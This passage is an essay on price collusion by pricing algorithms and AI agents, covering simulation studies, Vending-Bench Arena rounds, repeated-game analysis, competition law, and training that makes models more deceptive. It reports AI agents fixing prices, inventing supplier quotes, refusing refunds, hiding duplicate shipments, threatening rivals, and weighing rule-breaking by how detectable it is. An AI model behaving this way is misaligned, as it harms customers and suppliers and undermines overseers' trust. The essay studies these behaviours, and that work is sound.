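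The programs might have charged high prices only because they had not learned to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both returned to their old prices. The first program lost more from the episode than it gained. The programs had learned by trial and error to punish price cuts, as human cartels threaten to do. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, from about 85% of the gap with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

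The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, so a company would have to train its program in a simulation first, and the real market might behave differently.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from real markets. It studies German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Among stations with one or two close rivals, margins rose only where the station and all its close rivals appeared to have adopted the software. Collusion would produce this pattern, although some of the inferences about adoption may be wrong.

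### Language models in the same market

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because its training has already covered a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market like Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, the model received its costs, the recent history of prices and sales, and its own earlier notes, then chose a price. The two sellers could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

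Prices settled well above the competitive level, and how far above depended on wording in the instructions that a shop owner might consider unimportant. Both versions told the model to pursue long-run profit, but one also reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more of the product. Sellers without this reminder charged more and earned close to monopoly profits. They also expressed more concern in their notes about starting a price war.

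An owner could give such an instruction in good faith and end up with a company that serves her at its customers' expense.

### What brings prices down

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that programs kept prices high when they learned only from the price they charged, but brought prices close to the competitive level when they also worked out what they would have earned at other prices. A profit-seeking company would have no reason to choose the second kind of program if its rivals would also end up charging less.

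Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied a rule under which an online marketplace shows a seller to more customers for some time after it cuts its price. The rule makes breaking a collusive arrangement more profitable, and in their simulations it lowered prices. Shopping agents that always looked for the cheapest seller would not have quite the same effect, because they would stop favouring the seller that cut its price as soon as rivals matched the new price.

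Differences between sellers can also reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prices fell when some language-model sellers were more patient than others or had better data. Adding sellers also reduced collusion, but pairing a large model with a smaller one did not, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's prices. An economy run on copies of a few models would have fewer of the differences that lower prices.

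Telling the agents not to collude may achieve little. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested language models that chose how much to sell in a market where selling less raises the price for everyone. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to about 6% of runs when a separate system monitored the market and applied published penalties.

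### Cartels among vending machines

The sellers in those experiments only chose prices or quantities. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, several agents run machines at the same location for a year and can also send each other emails and money. They may trade and work together, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own bank balance. According to TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human names, so they could not tell which model they were dealing with.

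Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in February 2026. Inc. reported that its rivals were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three, and they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also directed rivals to expensive suppliers, raising their costs while they helped it raise prices.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, made less money than GPT-5.5, which behaved better. Both received hundreds of requests for refunds on faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them and invented quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and quoted real prices. However, GPT-5.5 took part in some price cartels, so it may have overcharged its customers.

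This result makes it harder to blame honesty for the poor earnings of the more honest Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that it fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, but lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it priced Coke well above its competitors, calling this premium positioning even after sales had stopped. None of these mistakes came from honesty, but honesty may have hurt it in bargaining. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that difference could be due to invented quotes.

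Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well are less reassuring, because it usually seemed worried about punishment when it turned down a chance to collude. If a company's agents fear only punishment, their behaviour will depend on how well the rules are enforced. In one case Opus 4.8 called the plan risky and probably against the rules. In another it noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination was not clearly forbidden, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude, saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

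In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel and finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

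Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the 13 runs with cartels were split at random between two groups of 12, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. Email volume does not explain the whole difference, since the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

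Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the July round. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic. At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of the market by product. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across all six games. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused.

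The newest round, in September, had no cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and decided against it each time.

| Round in 2026 | Games | Average final balance | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
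| July | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 took part in every game, and all three models broke agreements |
| September | 4 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

Fifteen games are too few to rank the models, especially as the line-up changed each time and an agent's conduct depends on its rivals. Opus 4.8 might have had a clean record in June if Fable 5 had not been there to invite it. The count of broken agreements can also mislead, because a model that never makes an agreement cannot break any. Still, the games show that several models from different companies will fix prices without anyone suggesting it, and that newer models are not always worse than older ones.

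### Why the July price floor collapsed

One agreement from the July round is simple enough to analyse as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. All three sellers paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified, Inc. Russia reports. The management accepted complaints throughout the round but never acted on any.

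Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine, which is close to how Arena customers behave. If all three sellers charge the floor price, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of $0.65 a bottle and earns $19.50 a day. If one seller charges $2.14 instead, it sells all 90 at a profit of $0.64 each and earns $57.60. But if the other two cut their price to $1.50 the next day and keep it there, nobody makes any profit from then on.

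The cheat has to weigh one very good day against all the ordinary days that follow. If a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth *δ* dollars today, keeping the agreement is worth

19.50 + 19.50*δ* + 19.50*δ*² + … = 19.50/(1 − *δ*).

Cheating is worth 57.60. The floor therefore holds if 19.50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 57.60, which means

*δ* ≥ 1 − 19.50/57.60 ≈ 0.66.

So each seller must value a dollar tomorrow at about two-thirds of a dollar today or more. Almost any business would, since at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today. On these assumptions the floor should have held easily, so it probably collapsed because of how the sellers expected each other to respond.

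| How the other sellers respond to $2.14 | Smallest *δ* at which the floor holds |
|---|---|
| They cut to $1.50 the next day and stay there | 0.66 |
| They take a week to notice, then cut to $1.50 and stay there | 0.94 |
| They match $2.14 the next day and go no lower | 0.99 |

Opus 5's first response was the mild one in the last row. If both rivals match the price and nobody goes lower, each seller earns $19.20 a day. The cheat gains $38.10 on the first day and then loses only $0.30 a day, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain. An agent that expected such a weak response would have good reason to cheat. The fixed end of the simulated year gives sellers another reason to cheat. No retaliation can follow the last day, so nobody has a reason to keep the agreement then. If the sellers all foresee this, the threat of retaliation also fails on the day before, and so on back to the start.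 Companies with no known final day don't have this problem, which could make real cartels more stable than simulated ones.

Collusion is also harder to sustain with more sellers. With *n* sellers, one that cheats multiplies its sales by about *n*, so the smallest *δ* that sustains collusion is roughly 1 − 1/*n*, or about a half for two sellers and nine-tenths for ten. Calvano's programs also colluded more weakly when there were more sellers.

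Speed works against buyers because it shortens the time a seller can profit from undercutting its rivals. If rivals check prices every minute instead of every day, they can retaliate within a minute, so the seller gains a minute of extra sales instead of a day's. Automated companies could do this with every product they sell. When everyone expects an instant match, sellers have little reason to cut prices, though the matching might look like keen competition to a customer.

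Buyers can still overpay after a cartel breaks down. If competition would have brought the price of a bottle down to $1.50, the cartel's price floor cost customers $58.50 a day. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement, they saved only one cent a bottle, or $0.90 a day.

### How competition law treats price-fixing by software

If people had exchanged the July emails, the case would have been straightforward under US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing agreements between competitors as illegal whether or not the prices are reasonable. The offence is complete once the parties agree, so breaking the agreement the next day is no defence. Even an offer that rivals reject can be illegal, because the Federal Trade Commission treats an invitation to collude as unfair competition.

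An agreement to fix prices is still illegal when sellers use software to carry it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices among themselves and then used pricing software to keep to those prices.

Calvano's programs are a much harder case because they never communicated. US courts generally don't find an agreement when sellers simply watch each other and charge similar high prices, even if each expects the others to follow. This rule made sense for human sellers, because a court can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. The rule also mattered less when people found it hard to keep prices high without talking. If programs can do so reliably, buyers could pay cartel prices without anyone having broken the law.

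European law is slightly broader, since it covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, an online booking system sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts and then applied the limit. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a company cannot escape liability for its prices by blaming an algorithm, any more than by blaming an employee. The law still allows a company to adapt independently to what its rivals do.

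Recent American cases have involved rivals that use the same software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over a program that used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using such data to recommend current rents, and to train its software only on data at least a year old. Courts have been less willing to act when rivals merely buy the same product. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the licences alone did not restrain competition between them.

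California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning those that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. A language model that runs several rival shops and looks up their prices might fit that description. Prosecutors would still have to show that the shops used it as part of an agreement, or that someone coerced them into charging its prices. Two fully automated companies running copies of one model could reach the same high price without an agreement or coercion, because the copies reason in the same way.

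Agents that make agreements may be easier to catch than people who do, because investigators can read the agents' emails and perhaps their written reasoning. A prosecutor might use Fable 5's remark about plausible deniability as evidence, for example. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended less on how harmful an action was than on how easily someone could detect it. If so, tighter enforcement against written agreements could push such agents to collude without communicating, as Calvano's programs did, which the law mostly permits.

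### Competing by deceiving

If the law did stop AI sellers from colluding, they would have to compete for customers, and a seller can win customers by misleading them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when developers train them to win. "Moloch" is a common name among writers on AI for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the sales experiment, a language model read a description of a real product and wrote a pitch for it. Another model played customers, who compared two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Another model checked each pitch for false claims against the product description.

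In the main result, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In similar experiments, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation in election campaigns, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The models had been instructed to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 pitches had been deceptive before training, a 14% rise would bring the number to between 11 and 12.

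The customers in this experiment never used the products, so a false claim could win a sale without leading to a complaint or a lost repeat order. The training therefore rewarded whatever sounded best, as the market for the herbal sleeping pill did. Training on results from real customers over several months might teach a model to be more careful about claims that people can check, but it would have less effect on quality that they can't check.

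September's Arena round is a less artificial example, because the models had no special training in deception and were competing for profit over a year. None of them colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In separate runs without competitors, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Another time it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

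Customers suffered as well. Opus 5.5 refused refunds. Grok 4.7 refused most of them and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Sellers did not need to deceive anyone to succeed. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in the single-agent test, at about $15,500, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. This result and GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 suggest that skill at buying and pricing can matter more than cheating. Sellers still have an incentive to cheat, because a skilled seller that also cheats could earn even more if nobody finds out.

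Buyers can therefore lose both when AI sellers stop competing and when they compete by deceiving buyers. Under the July floor, a bottle cost $2.15. Suppose competition brings the price down to $1.60, but sellers save money by leaving old stock in their machines and ignoring complaints, so that three bottles in ten are undrinkable. Customers then pay an average of $2.29 for each bottle they can drink. A ban on price-fixing would not help them. They would need a way to find out before buying which sellers cheat, or a regulator that makes the owners pay refunds.
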